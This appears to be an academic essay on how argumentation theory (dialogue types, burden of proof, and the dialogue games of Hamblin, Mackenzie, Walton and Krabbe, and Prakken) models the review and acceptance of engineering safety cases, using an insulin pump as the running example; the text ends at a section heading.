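# Dialogue games, burden of proof and pragma-dialectics as models of how safety arguments are accepted

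## Safety cases and the people who argue over them

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices write safety cases so that a regulator, a customer or a board of directors can decide whether the system may go into service. Because that decision depends on an argument, it is a natural subject for argumentation theory, the study of how people give reasons, question them and settle disagreements. Argumentation theorists have worked out rules for who may make which move in an exchange, who has to prove what, and when the exchange is over. The same rules can describe how a reviewer comes to accept a safety claim.

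Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their spread to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Regulators had mostly written detailed design rules and checked that companies followed them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a change in Europe that required developers and operators to show by reasoned argument that their systems were acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same method for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer than the alternatives would. Habli and colleagues call the evidence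 base poor, having found mostly literature reviews, interviews with practitioners and accounts of single projects.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the safety standard that Britain's Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts. The 2007 issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use and setting. The case has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case therefore has a claim about safety, evidence such as test results or analyses, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Buhl and colleagues stress that the claim has to be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "We followed the standard" and "we tested with the best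 available methods" may be part of the argument, but neither is a claim about an outcome.

Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, use a small example from a software engineering textbook by Ian Sommerville, a portable insulin pump. The device's software reads a blood sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the patient needs and drives a small motorised pump that injects it. The hazard analysis lists eight dangers, including a flat battery, infection, poor sensor contact and an insulin overdose, which can make blood sugar dangerously low. To guard against an overdose, the developer sets a limit, maxDose, and claims that no single dose will ever exceed it.

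Two pieces of evidence support the claim. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which in this case means that the condition "dose above maxDose" cannot occur. The other is a set of 400 tests in which no dose went over the limit.

Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram, and Yuan and Kelly give a small pattern that fits the pump. The top box contains the claim that no single dose exceeds maxDose. The strategy, noted below it, is to argue from two different kinds of evidence. Lines connect the strategy to two smaller boxes, which contain the sub-claims that the proof rules out an excessive dose and that extensive testing found none. A circle under each of these boxes represents the evidence, the proof for the first and the test records for the second.

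The two halves of the diagram make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Testing involves running the program and proof does not, so a mistake in one need not recur in the other. Tests alone can miss faults. A pump that computed an excessive dose once in every 134 would pass 400 randomly chosen tests about one time in twenty. But both halves rely on the same specification, so if the developer set maxDose too high for some patients, the proof and the tests would still succeed. Yuan and Kelly cite a real accident of this type, in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind in 1993, touched down on one wheel, and had no brakes for about nine seconds. The software conformed to its specification, but the designers had specified that the brakes should work only once both wheels were down.

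Yuan and Kelly's wording also leaves a smaller gap, because their claim concerns the dose that the software *computes*. To assure a patient that the pump never *delivers* more than maxDose, the developer also has to argue that the motor injects what the software orders. Neither the proof nor the tests, as Yuan and Kelly word them, cover that step.

### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides.

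The defence arrangement of 2007 is more complicated. The contractor writes the case on behalf of the Duty Holder, a ministry official with specific responsibility for the system's safety. The ministry may choose to have an Independent Safety Auditor check the work. The case is accepted when the contractor and the Duty Holder agree that the evidence shows every risk to be tolerable or better, and that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If they cannot agree, they negotiate, with an independent arbitrator whom both accept.

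Job titles vary this much between industries, so it helps to name the roles by what people do in the argument. The *proponent* puts forward and defends the safety claim, and is usually the developer or operator. The *challenger* questions or attacks the claim, but need not believe that the system is unsafe. An auditor who asks how the developer chose the 400 tests is a challenger even if the auditor thinks the pump is safe. The *adjudicator* is a third party who decides whether the claim is accepted. One person can fill two of these roles, such as a regulator who both questions the case and rules on it. The 2007 standard comes close to having no adjudicator, because the contractor writes the case on behalf of the Duty Holder, the same official who agrees to accept the risks. The arbitrator becomes involved only after a deadlock.

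### A proof to check, or a position to defend

New information can undermine a safety case after a reviewer has accepted it, so accepting one differs from checking a mathematical proof. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion will still follow from the premises whatever anyone learns later. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion C, then Γ together with any further statement φ still entails C. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

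Hawkins describes safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but not certain. They are also *defeasible*, meaning that a new fact can remove the reason to believe the conclusion while every premise stays true. Suppose an insulin pump produced no overdose in 400 tests, and someone reading the test records notices that the glucose sensor was working perfectly in all of them. The test result is still true, but it now gives little reason to trust the pump with a badly connected sensor, a hazard that was on the pump's hazard list from the start.

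The view of a safety argument as a proof does fit one part of the pump's case, the mathematical derivation inside the formal verification. No later discovery will make a correct derivation incorrect. But someone may later discover that the mathematical model left out something about the real device, and patients depend on the step from model to device.

A *defeater* is a reason that, if it stands, undermines a claim or the step that leads to it. Safety engineers sort defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim directly, as a hospital record of a dose above maxDose would. The discovery about the sensor is an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the inference from the tests but leaves open whether the claim is true. Some writers add undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence itself, such as a suspicion that the test records belong to an older version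 of the software. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, warns that a "defeater" may fail to defeat anything. Developers can answer it, which restores the claim.

Hawkins shows this happening with his own simplified example of an infusion pump, which is claimed to be adequately safe for routine use. One challenge is that a user might modify the pump, so that the design document no longer describes the device the patient is using. The developer answers with pre-release tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. The Working Group considers the same doubt about a hypothetical insulin pump, but answers that the patients are trustworthy, that nobody has reported an unapproved modification, and that the pump's built-in consistency checks would probably catch one. A reasonable reviewer might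 accept either answer, but Hawkins's would fail if someone showed that the sealed pump could be opened, while a single report of a home-modified pump would weaken the Working Group's.

Some challenges have no counter-argument. Hawkins also imagines that experience with earlier infusion pumps has revealed allergic reactions to their materials, a hazard missing from the developer's list. The developer has to concede the point, add the hazard and deal with it.

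In this second view, a safety case is a position that its proponent defends against questions, and acceptance means the proponent has successfully defended it against those asked so far. Hawkins calls the process a "conversation" between the developer and the challenger.

A defender of the proof picture could reply that defeasibility calls only for careful authors who update their documents, and that one person can look for defeaters alone. Hawkins partly agrees. He wants developers to list challenges to their own case at each step of building it, because challenges that arrive only at the final review come too late to change the design. Confirmation bias, the habit of collecting what supports a conclusion one already holds, makes this difficult. In the mailing-list thread *Safety Cases*, Bishop quotes a message in which the safety researcher Andrew Rae suggested that developers ask which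 tests would reveal the problem if the system did *not* have the properties it needs. Few people readily ask that about their own work, and a developer who does is already arguing both sides.

The Working Group concedes a more practical worry, that each answer will invite a new challenge and the exchange will never end. It proposes applying a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument and stopping when the list runs out. This gives the exchange a definite end, but reviewers may miss problems that the guidewords don't prompt them to look for.

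### The missing challenger

The Ministry of Defence at one time called for safety arguments to be challenged much as they would be in a dialogue. Under clause 9.5.6 of Defence Standard 00-56, which Yuan and Kelly reproduce, the evidence and arguments in a safety case "should be challenged in an attempt to refute them" throughout the life of the system. The clause defines counter-evidence as newly discovered evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument. Under the clause, sound safety management includes searching for counter-evidence, recording it, analysing it and acting on it, and the safety case should contain a record of this work.

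It is less clear how far this passage bound anyone. Yuan and Kelly cite the 2004 issue. The mandatory part of the 2007 issue contains no such clause, and the passage probably belongs to the accompanying guidance, which contractors did not have to follow. The mandatory text of 2007 required contractors to record and analyse data from the system in use. Where the data might refute the safety case, they had to find out the true situation and, if the refutation held, correct the system. It did not require them to set out to refute their own case.

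The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the eighth issue of the mandatory part, makes the duty firmer. Contractors "shall" now carry out engineering activities capable of detecting counter-evidence. A note adds that when an autonomous system behaves unexpectedly, somebody has to work out whether the behaviour is part of the design or counts against the system's safety. Requiring activities that can detect counter-evidence is still weaker than requiring an attempt to refute the case, and the duty falls on the contractor, who is the proponent. Contractors must also give an independent auditor reasonable access "if one is appointed".

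So a system can go through the whole procedure without a determined challenger, and Tim Kelly, who helped develop the modern methods for writing safety cases, has complained that this happens. Drawing on an article Kelly published in 2008, Yuan and Kelly write that a successful review needs one person to develop and defend the argument and another to criticise its assumptions, and that too often the critic is missing, though they give no figures. Habli and colleagues cite the same article for a related problem, an imbalance of skills between the developers who write safety cases and the assessors who judge them. The official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod raised a similar concern, calling that aircraft's safety case essentially a paperwork exercise.

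### Three theories of argument

If acceptance is the outcome of an exchange, it matters how people conduct the exchange, and three bodies of theory bear on that.

Dialogue games are rules for conversations. They fix which moves each party may make and keep a running record, called the commitment store, of what each has stated or conceded. The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out the idea in *Fallacies* (1970), and Jim Mackenzie, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed it. Yuan and Kelly proposed using such games for safety review, which led to software called the Argument Review Tool.

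Burden of proof comes from law, where courts need to know who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. Richard Whately carried the idea into the general theory of argument in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). Safety cases contain a version of it. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing pragma-dialectics at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s. It combines pragmatics, the study of how people use language, with dialectics, the study of critical exchange. Its central ideal is the critical discussion, which has rules that two parties should follow if they want to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits.

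## Is a safety review persuasion, inquiry or deliberation?

The rules that suit a dialogue depend on its purpose. A seller may keep quiet about the lowest price he would take, but a doctor working with a colleague on a diagnosis should not hide a test result. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) therefore sorts dialogues into types by the situation that starts them, what each party wants, and the goal the parties share. Two people may each want to win an argument, for example, while sharing the goal of settling the question.

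The table lists the five types of dialogue that matter for a safety review, with an example of each from a review of the insulin pump. The types come from Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

| Type | Starting situation | What each party wants | Shared goal | In a review of the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To persuade the other party | To resolve or clarify the issue | The assessor doubts that 400 tests are enough, and the developer defends them |
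| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove a hypothesis | Both sides investigate whether a loose sensor could cause an overdose |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | To decide on the best available action | The regulator and its advisers consider whether patients should have the pump |
| Information-seeking | A need for information | To get or give information | To exchange information | The assessor asks which software version the developer tested |
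| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get what one most wants | A settlement both can live with | The parties bargain over how often the developer must report faults |

Walton and Krabbe also listed the quarrel as a type of dialogue. McBurney and Parsons, in *Chance Discovery Using Dialectical Argumentation*, added discovery dialogue, in which the parties look for something none of them could name at the start, such as an unsuspected hazard.

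Walton and Krabbe classify dialogues with a short series of yes-or-no questions, reproduced in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue* by Walton, Atkinson and colleagues. If there is a conflict and the parties want to resolve it, they are in a persuasion dialogue. If they only want a settlement, they are negotiating. Parties with no conflict but a common problem are conducting an inquiry if the problem is theoretical and a deliberation if it is practical.

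A safety review is hard to classify even at the first of these questions. The developer claims that the pump is safe, and the assessor, who has just opened the file, has no view yet. One could call this a conflict between a claim and a doubt, or a problem that the two share, which is either whether the pump is safe or whether to let patients use it.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that the notion of a dialogue type mixes a kind of real event with an ideal for judging such events. People in safety reviews probably do some persuasion, some inquiry and some deliberation, so it is more useful to ask which ideal to hold them to.

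### The case for persuasion

The developer comes to the review with a fixed claim, that the pump is safe enough for its stated use, and the assessor withholds agreement. In the simplest kind of dispute, the opponent is committed only to doubting the thesis, not to denying it (Krabbe 1999, *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*). Only the developer therefore has something to prove, and has to do so from premises that the assessor accepts. A test report that the assessor thinks is forged will not help. Walton and Krabbe call this kind of exchange a dissent, a persuasion dialogue in which one side has a thesis and the other has doubts.

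Walton's example, adapted from Henry Prakken, is a small safety review. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but denies that this makes it safe, since newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters and cites a consumer magazine that rates the car as safe. Olga objects that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul replies that rapid acceleration sometimes helps a driver avoid an accident.

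Paul argues like an advocate, which is the trouble with classifying the review as persuasion. On Walton's definition, one party rationally persuades another of a claim when the other does not yet accept the claim but does accept the premises offered for it, and the argument is valid by criteria the parties set at the start. The premises need not be true. Walton also says that participants in a persuasion dialogue present only the information that helps their own side. A developer who knew that the glucose sensor had worked perfectly in all 400 tests could therefore leave that out, and would win if the assessor never asked.

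Godden and Wells (2022) argue in *Burdens of Proposing* that theorists exaggerate how adversarial persuasion is. They describe the parties as jointly testing whether a claim is acceptable, and say that everyone gains if the parties accept only reasonable claims. This is a fair account of the benefits of persuasion, but it gives a company with a product to sell no new reason to volunteer bad news. A safety review modelled on persuasion therefore needs a separate duty to disclose, which comes from the cooperative types of dialogue.

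### The case for inquiry

Whether the pump can deliver an overdose is a question of fact. Both sides should want the true answer, since an overdose can harm the patient and ruin the developer. The stakes call for a high standard of proof, and on Walton's account inquiry has the highest standard of any dialogue type. In an inquiry, the parties collect all the available evidence and then prove the statement, disprove it, or show that nobody can do either.

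A safety review differs from an inquiry, in which all the participants collaborate, because one party wrote the case and will lose money if it fails. A crash investigation run by people who did not build the aircraft comes much closer to the ideal of inquiry.

The other problem is that the strictest form of inquiry is *cumulative*, which means that a statement, once accepted, stays accepted until the inquiry closes. The purpose is to avoid reopening the question. Safety arguments are defeasible, so a rule against withdrawal would force the parties to keep relying on the 400 tests after somebody noticed the problem with the sensor.

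Walton concedes that cumulativeness suits only one end of a spectrum. Black and Hunter, whose work Walton describes, built a looser model for medical staff who each know part of what matters to a patient's care. They judge a dialogue by comparing its result with what a single agent holding all the participants' beliefs would conclude. This would be a good standard for a safety review even if the review is not an inquiry. If the developer knew about the sensor and the assessor knew why sensors matter, a review that accepted the tests would not meet that standard.

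### The case for deliberation

A safety review of a pump resembles deliberation because someone has to decide whether patients may use it. Walton and colleagues point out that doing nothing also counts as a choice when it has significant consequences. Without the pump, patients go on injecting themselves, with the errors that this involves. Whether the pump is "safe enough" also depends on how much risk is worth taking for what benefit, which is partly a matter of values.

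McBurney and Parsons, in *Intelligent Systems to Support Deliberative Democracy in Environmental Regulation*, make a similar case for new chemicals. The science is often inconclusive. Formaldehyde caused nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, and two theoretically credible models of the risk from aflatoxin in peanuts differed by a factor of 40,000. Wrongly approving a chemical also hurts different people from wrongly refusing one. McBurney and Parsons conclude that regulators should deliberate in public, partly because more participants will think of more hazards. Thalidomide, for example, was tested on animals and people, but the tests missed its harm to fetuses because none of the subjects was pregnant.

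All of this supports deliberation about the licence, but the safety claim is still a factual claim rather than a proposal. Whether the pump can inject more than maxDose does not depend on what anyone wants, and a group's urgent need for a pump adds no evidence that it is safe. On Walton's account, deliberation also ends with the best option on the table, even if it is only marginally better than the rest, so the chosen pump may still be dangerous.

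The developer does not fit the deliberation model either. Walton and colleagues say that participants in a deliberation should not start out committed to one option, and that they must share their preferences and information. A developer applying for a licence is already committed to one option when the review begins.

The most defensible reading is that a safety review combines two dialogues, one about the safety claim and one about the licence. The parties argue about whether the claim stands in a persuasion dialogue that adds some of the duties of inquiry. The regulator then deliberates about what to do given the result.

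### What the classification changes

Suppose the assessor notices the perfect sensor halfway through the review. What the parties should do next depends on whether they are engaged in persuasion, inquiry or deliberation.

In a persuasion dialogue the developer may withdraw the argument from testing. But Krabbe holds that a party who retracts a reason should also retract the reasons linked to it in the same argument and anything offered in its support. The developer should therefore also withdraw any defence of the test design, but can keep the formal proof, which is a separate argument. A developer who retracts the main claim loses the dialogue. Krabbe expects the rules on retraction to be strict in an inquiry and fairly permissive in a deliberation, where Walton and colleagues regard abandoning a proposal as progress, not defeat.

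Who bears the burden of proof also depends on the type of dialogue. In a dissent, the developer bears it from the opening. In an inquiry, the participants share the work of proving or disproving the claim, so the assessor would have to help find out what the pump does with a loose sensor. A deliberation has no thesis at the opening, so on Walton's view there is no burden of proof at that stage.

Confusion about the type of dialogue does most harm when someone stays silent. In a persuasion dialogue, if the developer has no answer about the sensor, the claim loses support, and an assessor who accepts the premises and the inference and has nothing to add is rationally obliged to accept the conclusion. In an inquiry, silence from both sides may only mean that nobody has the evidence, and "not proved either way" is a proper result. In a deliberation, an undefended proposal can remain under consideration.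 So an assessor who thinks of a meeting as fact-finding may say nothing about the tests, and the developer, who thinks of it as persuasion, may believe that the assessor has conceded the point.

Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues* that people claim, question and concede in both persuasion and deliberation, and that an observer who cannot see their intentions may be unable to tell which is happening. Their software simulates three diners choosing a restaurant in both ways. The persuasion ends when all three accept the restaurant the persuader had in mind. The deliberation ends when all three accept the same restaurant, whichever it is, and can show, without appealing to private preferences, that it is acceptable under a rule they have built together.

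When an exchange about the pump can stop depends on which type of dialogue it is. Persuasion stops when the developer has met the burden of proof or when further argument is clearly pointless, and inquiry stops when the evidence runs out. Deliberation may have to stop earlier because delay can also do harm, and it may end with the choice of a different pump.

### Moving from one dialogue to another

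People often change from one type of dialogue to another, which Walton and Krabbe call a *dialectical shift*. In a stock example, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture, decide that they need a hammer and a nail, and start negotiating over who will fetch which. The negotiation helps the deliberation, because without a hammer they would need another plan. Walton and Krabbe call such a helpful shift an *embedding*. When a pay negotiation turns into a shouting match, the shift is illicit, because the quarrel obstructs the parties' original goal.

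Much of a safety review consists of embeddings, in which one type of dialogue takes place inside another. For example, the assessor breaks off an argument about the tests to ask which software version they used, then returns to the argument with the answer. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1992) explains several fallacies as illicit shifts between dialogues. A move that is proper in one dialogue can become a trick when someone carries it unannounced into another.

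### Walton's mixed dialogue, tried on a licence

If the regulator deliberates about the licence while the parties argue about the claim, the two dialogues have to join somewhere, and Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, proposes where. An earlier model by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons divides deliberation into eight stages: open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. Walton groups these into an opening, a middle and a closing stage. In the opening stage, participants can suggest ideas without having to defend them, and may criticise their own. In the middle stage, the only one with a burden of proof, they make firm proposals, attack each other's, and must give reasons when challenged. Walton argues that the deliberation has then shifted into an embedded persuasion dialogue, and that it shifts back when the group decides.

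One of Walton's examples, taken from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, resembles licensing. A man finds a purse on the pavement and a stranger claims it. The finder keeps it until the stranger describes exactly what is inside. The finder has to decide whether to hand it over, but their discussion is about whether the stranger owns it. A regulator likewise withholds the licence while the parties discuss whether the pump is safe.

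That part of the thesis holds, but a safety review lacks deliberation's opening stage. A licence application contains a complete proposal, because the developer's design office did the brainstorming earlier. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013), in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, classify an exchange in which one party argues for a particular action from the start as persuasion over action, not deliberation. By that criterion, the regulator and the developer begin in the middle stage.

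The burden of proof is a more serious difficulty. Walton concludes that neither side should bear a heavier burden when a deliberation opens, even where the public could suffer serious harm. The proposal with the strongest support wins. If someone produces even slight evidence of serious, irreversible harm, the proposer must show that the proposal is safe, to a standard that depends on how grave and how likely the harm is and what benefits would offset it.

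This works if somebody raises the harm, but safety reviews often lack critics. If nobody mentions it, because the assessor is overworked or lacks the skills, the threshold stays where it was under Walton's rule, and a weak argument for the licence beats no argument against it. If the regulator instead presumes that the pump is unsafe, as Buhl and colleagues do, the same weak argument fails.

Walton can reply that refusing an application can also harm people, and that a heavy burden of proof fixed in advance could hide those harms. But a government can weigh them before any application arrives, when it decides what applicants must show. Walton's analysis of a dispute over imported drug ingredients supports this. After contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, had killed patients, an American legislator suggested that importers should have to prove their shipments safe, instead of the regulator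 having to prove them unsafe. On one reading that Walton considers, the deliberation is about who should bear the burden. Once the legislature has decided this, the review of a single product can start with the burden already assigned.

Godden and Wells doubt that the shift explains anything. They argue that a burden arises whenever someone makes a claim that others do not accept, and that saying the dialogue has "become" persuasion only relabels this burden. Even someone who merely proposes an option must show that it is possible, permitted, useful for the goal and practicable. Someone who recommends it must also show that the group ought to adopt it. An engineer who suggests fitting the pump with a mechanical stop has only the first burden, whereas a developer who asks for a licence is making a recommendation and has both.

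They are right that the label matters little by itself, but the rules attached to it still matter. Godden and Wells quote a later paper in which Walton, Toniolo and Norman let an undefended proposal remain under consideration and even win if no alternative exists. Godden and Wells would have the proposer withdraw it until someone can defend it. Their rule is better for a safety claim, because a review under time pressure may well run out of alternatives.

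### Bargaining over conditions

Regulators often attach conditions to a licence, and they and the developer can properly negotiate those that are matters of cost and convenience, such as how often the developer reports faults or who pays for an inspection. In Walton's example, a homeowner and a contractor are haggling over the price of a basement when the contractor has to convince the homeowner that the building code requires walls of a certain thickness. They can't bargain over the code, so they must stop negotiating for a while and argue about what it requires.

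A safety review can also slide in the opposite direction, into negotiation. The assessor asks how the pump behaves when its sensor is badly connected. The developer has no answer but offers to sell only a thousand pumps in the first year and to report every month, and the assessor drops the question. The deal exposes fewer people to the risk, but nobody has given a reason to think that the pump is safe with a badly connected sensor, and the record will show the safety claim as accepted. The parties have settled a conflict of opinion as if it were a conflict of interests, using a type of dialogue in which, as Walton says, truth is secondary to the bargain.

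The shift is illicit because it ends the argument without answering the doubt. Limiting the licence to hospital wards where a nurse checks each patient's blood sugar by another method would answer it. The developer would then be making a narrower claim and would have to defend it with evidence about nurses and wards. A regulator might also grant a limited trial while recording that the claim remains unproved. That would be a deliberate decision to take a risk, and it would not be mistaken for persuasion.

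The 2007 British defence standard told parties who disagreed about the evidence to negotiate, which came close to inviting a shift from argument to bargaining. An arbitrator reduces this danger only by asking for reasons rather than a compromise.

### A reviewer who already believes the claim

An assessor with twenty years' experience of infusion pumps might look at a pump's hardware, recognise a sound design, and be privately sure that the pump is safe. She might then read the safety case and find it bad, because the tests are unrepresentative and the step from software to motor is missing.

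Walton's definition of persuasion applies only to someone who does not yet accept the claim, so it does not cover a reviewer who already accepts that the system is safe. Taken literally, it leaves the developer with nothing more to do. In an inquiry, the reviewer would contribute her own evidence, because the aim is to find the truth and it does not matter who supplies the evidence. In a deliberation, she might vote for the licence.

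The persuasion model can still fit a reviewer who already expects to be convinced, if we look at what she has accepted in the dialogue rather than what she believes. McBurney and Parsons observe that commitment in a dialogue game need not amount to belief, and the opponent in Krabbe's account needs only a position of doubt. A reviewer can hold that position while privately expecting the doubt to prove unfounded. In *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013) draw a related distinction between a burden that concerns a person's attitude to a statement and one that concerns who has to argue for it. The developer may therefore still have to argue for a claim that the reviewer already believes. They also maintain that an uneven duty to argue can help a discussion even when truth is its only aim.

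On Godden and Wells's account, she can object that a claim was made irresponsibly, even if it is right, because the person who made it could not defend it. Anyone may supply the missing defence. The claim then stands, but so does the criticism of the person who made it. That criticism matters in safety work because a developer who does not know why the pump is safe will not know which change to the motor or the software would make it unsafe.

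So she should reject the case as written and record her reasons for confidence so that others can examine them. Her twenty years' experience is evidence, but it can mislead if the new pump differs from the old ones in a way she has not noticed. If the developer then adopts her argument, someone else should review it, because she has become one of its proponents.

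## The rules of a dialogue game

A party's commitments in a dialogue need not match its beliefs, so the rules of a dialogue game have to specify how each party gains and loses commitments. Charles Hamblin called such games dialectical systems and defined one as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010).

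A dialogue game consists of a list of permitted moves, a protocol that sets which moves may follow which, rules on how each move changes the commitment stores, and rules on when the game ends and who wins. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, compares the main games in these terms and finds that six moves are common. In the table, φ is any statement the parties argue about.

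| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | Asserts φ | Adds φ | Challenge φ, concede φ, claim the opposite |
| Question φ | Asks whether the other party holds φ | None | Claim φ, claim the opposite, decline to commit |
| Challenge φ | Asks why φ is so | None | Argue for φ, retract φ |
| Argue for φ | Gives reasons for φ | Adds the reasons and, in some games, φ | Challenge or concede a reason; in some games, a counterargument |
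| Concede φ | Accepts φ | Adds φ | None |
| Retract φ | Withdraws φ | Removes φ | None |

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the players' commitment stores determine the outcome. The proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. In conflict resolution, a third party can decide the outcome whatever the stores contain. For example, a court can convict a defendant who maintains his innocence, and a regulator can refuse a licence to a developer who still stands by the claim.

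### Hamblin, Mackenzie and the circular answer

"The pump is safe, therefore the pump is safe" is a valid deduction in formal logic because the conclusion follows from the premise, but it is useless to an assessor who has asked for a reason. According to Moore and Hobbes (1996) in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, theorists built dialogue games largely to make up for such gaps in formal logic.

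Hamblin's 1970 game, the Why-Because System with Questions, has two players, White and Black, who take turns. Its central rule, set out in Walton's *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (2011), is that a player asked "Why A?" must assert A, say "no commitment A", or offer a statement B together with "if B then A".

Hamblin's game lets a developer answer "why is the pump safe?" by repeating that it is safe. Hamblin considered a rule that any reasons given in reply to a challenge must already be in both players' commitment stores, but it would also have allowed the repetition. He thought the rule unnecessarily strong, and it would be for a safety review, because the developer could never support the claim with a test report that the assessor had not already accepted.

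Jim Mackenzie's system DC (1979) rules out circular answers. A challenge to P replaces P with "why P?" in the challenger's commitment store. The other player must then withdraw P, give a reason that is not itself under challenge, or show that the challenger's own commitments already imply P. Suppose the developer claims that the pump is safe and the assessor challenges this. The developer cites the test report, and the assessor challenges that too. The developer cannot defend the report by saying that the pump is safe, because that statement is still under challenge.

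DC also has a "resolution demand", which lets one player require the other to resolve inconsistent commitments. Mackenzie combined this with a rule that silence means consent, so a statement by either player enters both players' commitment stores and stays in the listener's until the listener withdraws or challenges it.

In *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) had two programs debate capital punishment under a slightly amended DC. One program, Simon, said that capital punishment was acceptable, which also put the statement into its opponent's store. When the opponent, Chris, replied that it was not acceptable, Simon demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction, although Chris had never contradicted itself. The researchers judged 19 of the 258 moves that the rules allowed to be fallacious, and 24 of the referee's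 35 rulings against a move to be wrong. The programs chose their moves at random, so these figures show that the rules can fail but not how often they would fail between people.

In a safety review, the two-store rule would treat an assessor as having accepted every sentence of a long safety case that she had not yet objected to. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) explains that the logician Rod Girle kept the rule in his later system DL3 on the ground that we mostly believe what people say. That may be true of conversation, but an assessor is not supposed to take the developer's word.

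Mackenzie also did not define when a DC dialogue ends or who wins it, and the players may say almost anything except when replying to questions, challenges and resolution demands. In Prakken's example of a dialogue that DC allows, one player claims p, the other claims q, the first asks about r, the second denies r, and the first retracts s.

### Walton and Krabbe's two games

In Walton and Krabbe's (1995) permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD), each party has its own commitment store, divided into *assertions*, which the party has put forward and must defend if challenged, and *concessions*, which it has merely accepted and doesn't have to defend. For example, an assessor who concedes that the 400 tests produced no overdose doesn't have to prove it.

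In PPD, a party must reply to every challenge and every argument in the other's last turn, and must back a challenged assertion with at least one argument in its next move. These duties prevent much of the aimless exchange that DC permits. The dialogue also ends after a number of turns fixed in advance, and a party wins only if the other has conceded the disputed assertion or retracted its own.

"Permissive" means that the parties may retract earlier statements, within limits. A retraction counts only if the party's remaining commitments no longer imply the statement. If a party's commitments imply something the other has asserted, the party must either concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

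The companion game, rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD), covers only what the parties' existing commitments logically imply, so it is close to checking a proof. In a review of the pump, the parties could use RPD to settle whether the formal derivation is valid, but they would need something like PPD to argue about whether the mathematical model matches the device.

PPD has a serious weakness for safety arguments. Its logic is monotonic, and a party can attack an argument only by challenging its premises. Prakken illustrates this with the dialogue about Paul's car. When Paul argues that the car is safe because it has an airbag, PPD treats him as also asserting "if it has an airbag, it is safe". Olga must either concede that conditional, and with it the whole dispute, or challenge it and wait for Paul's reasons. She cannot reply directly that airbags have been known to inflate without cause.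 She also cannot postpone her answer, because PPD requires her to respond to everything at once.

### Prakken's framework

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, corrects both faults. The logic is defeasible, so a party may make a counterargument while accepting every premise of the argument it attacks. Every move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move by the other party, though not necessarily the latest, so a party can go back to an earlier move and give a new reply.

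Each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A player can attack a claim by challenging it, or surrender by conceding it. The player who made the claim can attack the challenge by giving an argument, or surrender by retracting the claim. The other player can attack that argument by challenging a premise or giving a counterargument, or surrender by conceding its conclusion. Conceding one premise leaves the rest of the argument open to attack.

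The replies form a tree, and the outcome depends on a recursive rule:

> A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is *out*. Otherwise it is *out*.

A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. The proponent is currently winning if the opening claim is in, and the opponent is winning if it is out. This determines who is winning at any point, including when the parties run out of time, whereas PPD may end without a winner if both sides hold firm.

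Prakken proves that, in a finite dialogue without surrenders, the proponent is winning exactly when the defended premises justify the claim in the underlying logic, provided the parties have stated every counterargument that can be built from the material they have put forward. This condition is demanding, since the guarantee no longer holds if an assessor overlooks an available counterargument.

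### The pump, move by move

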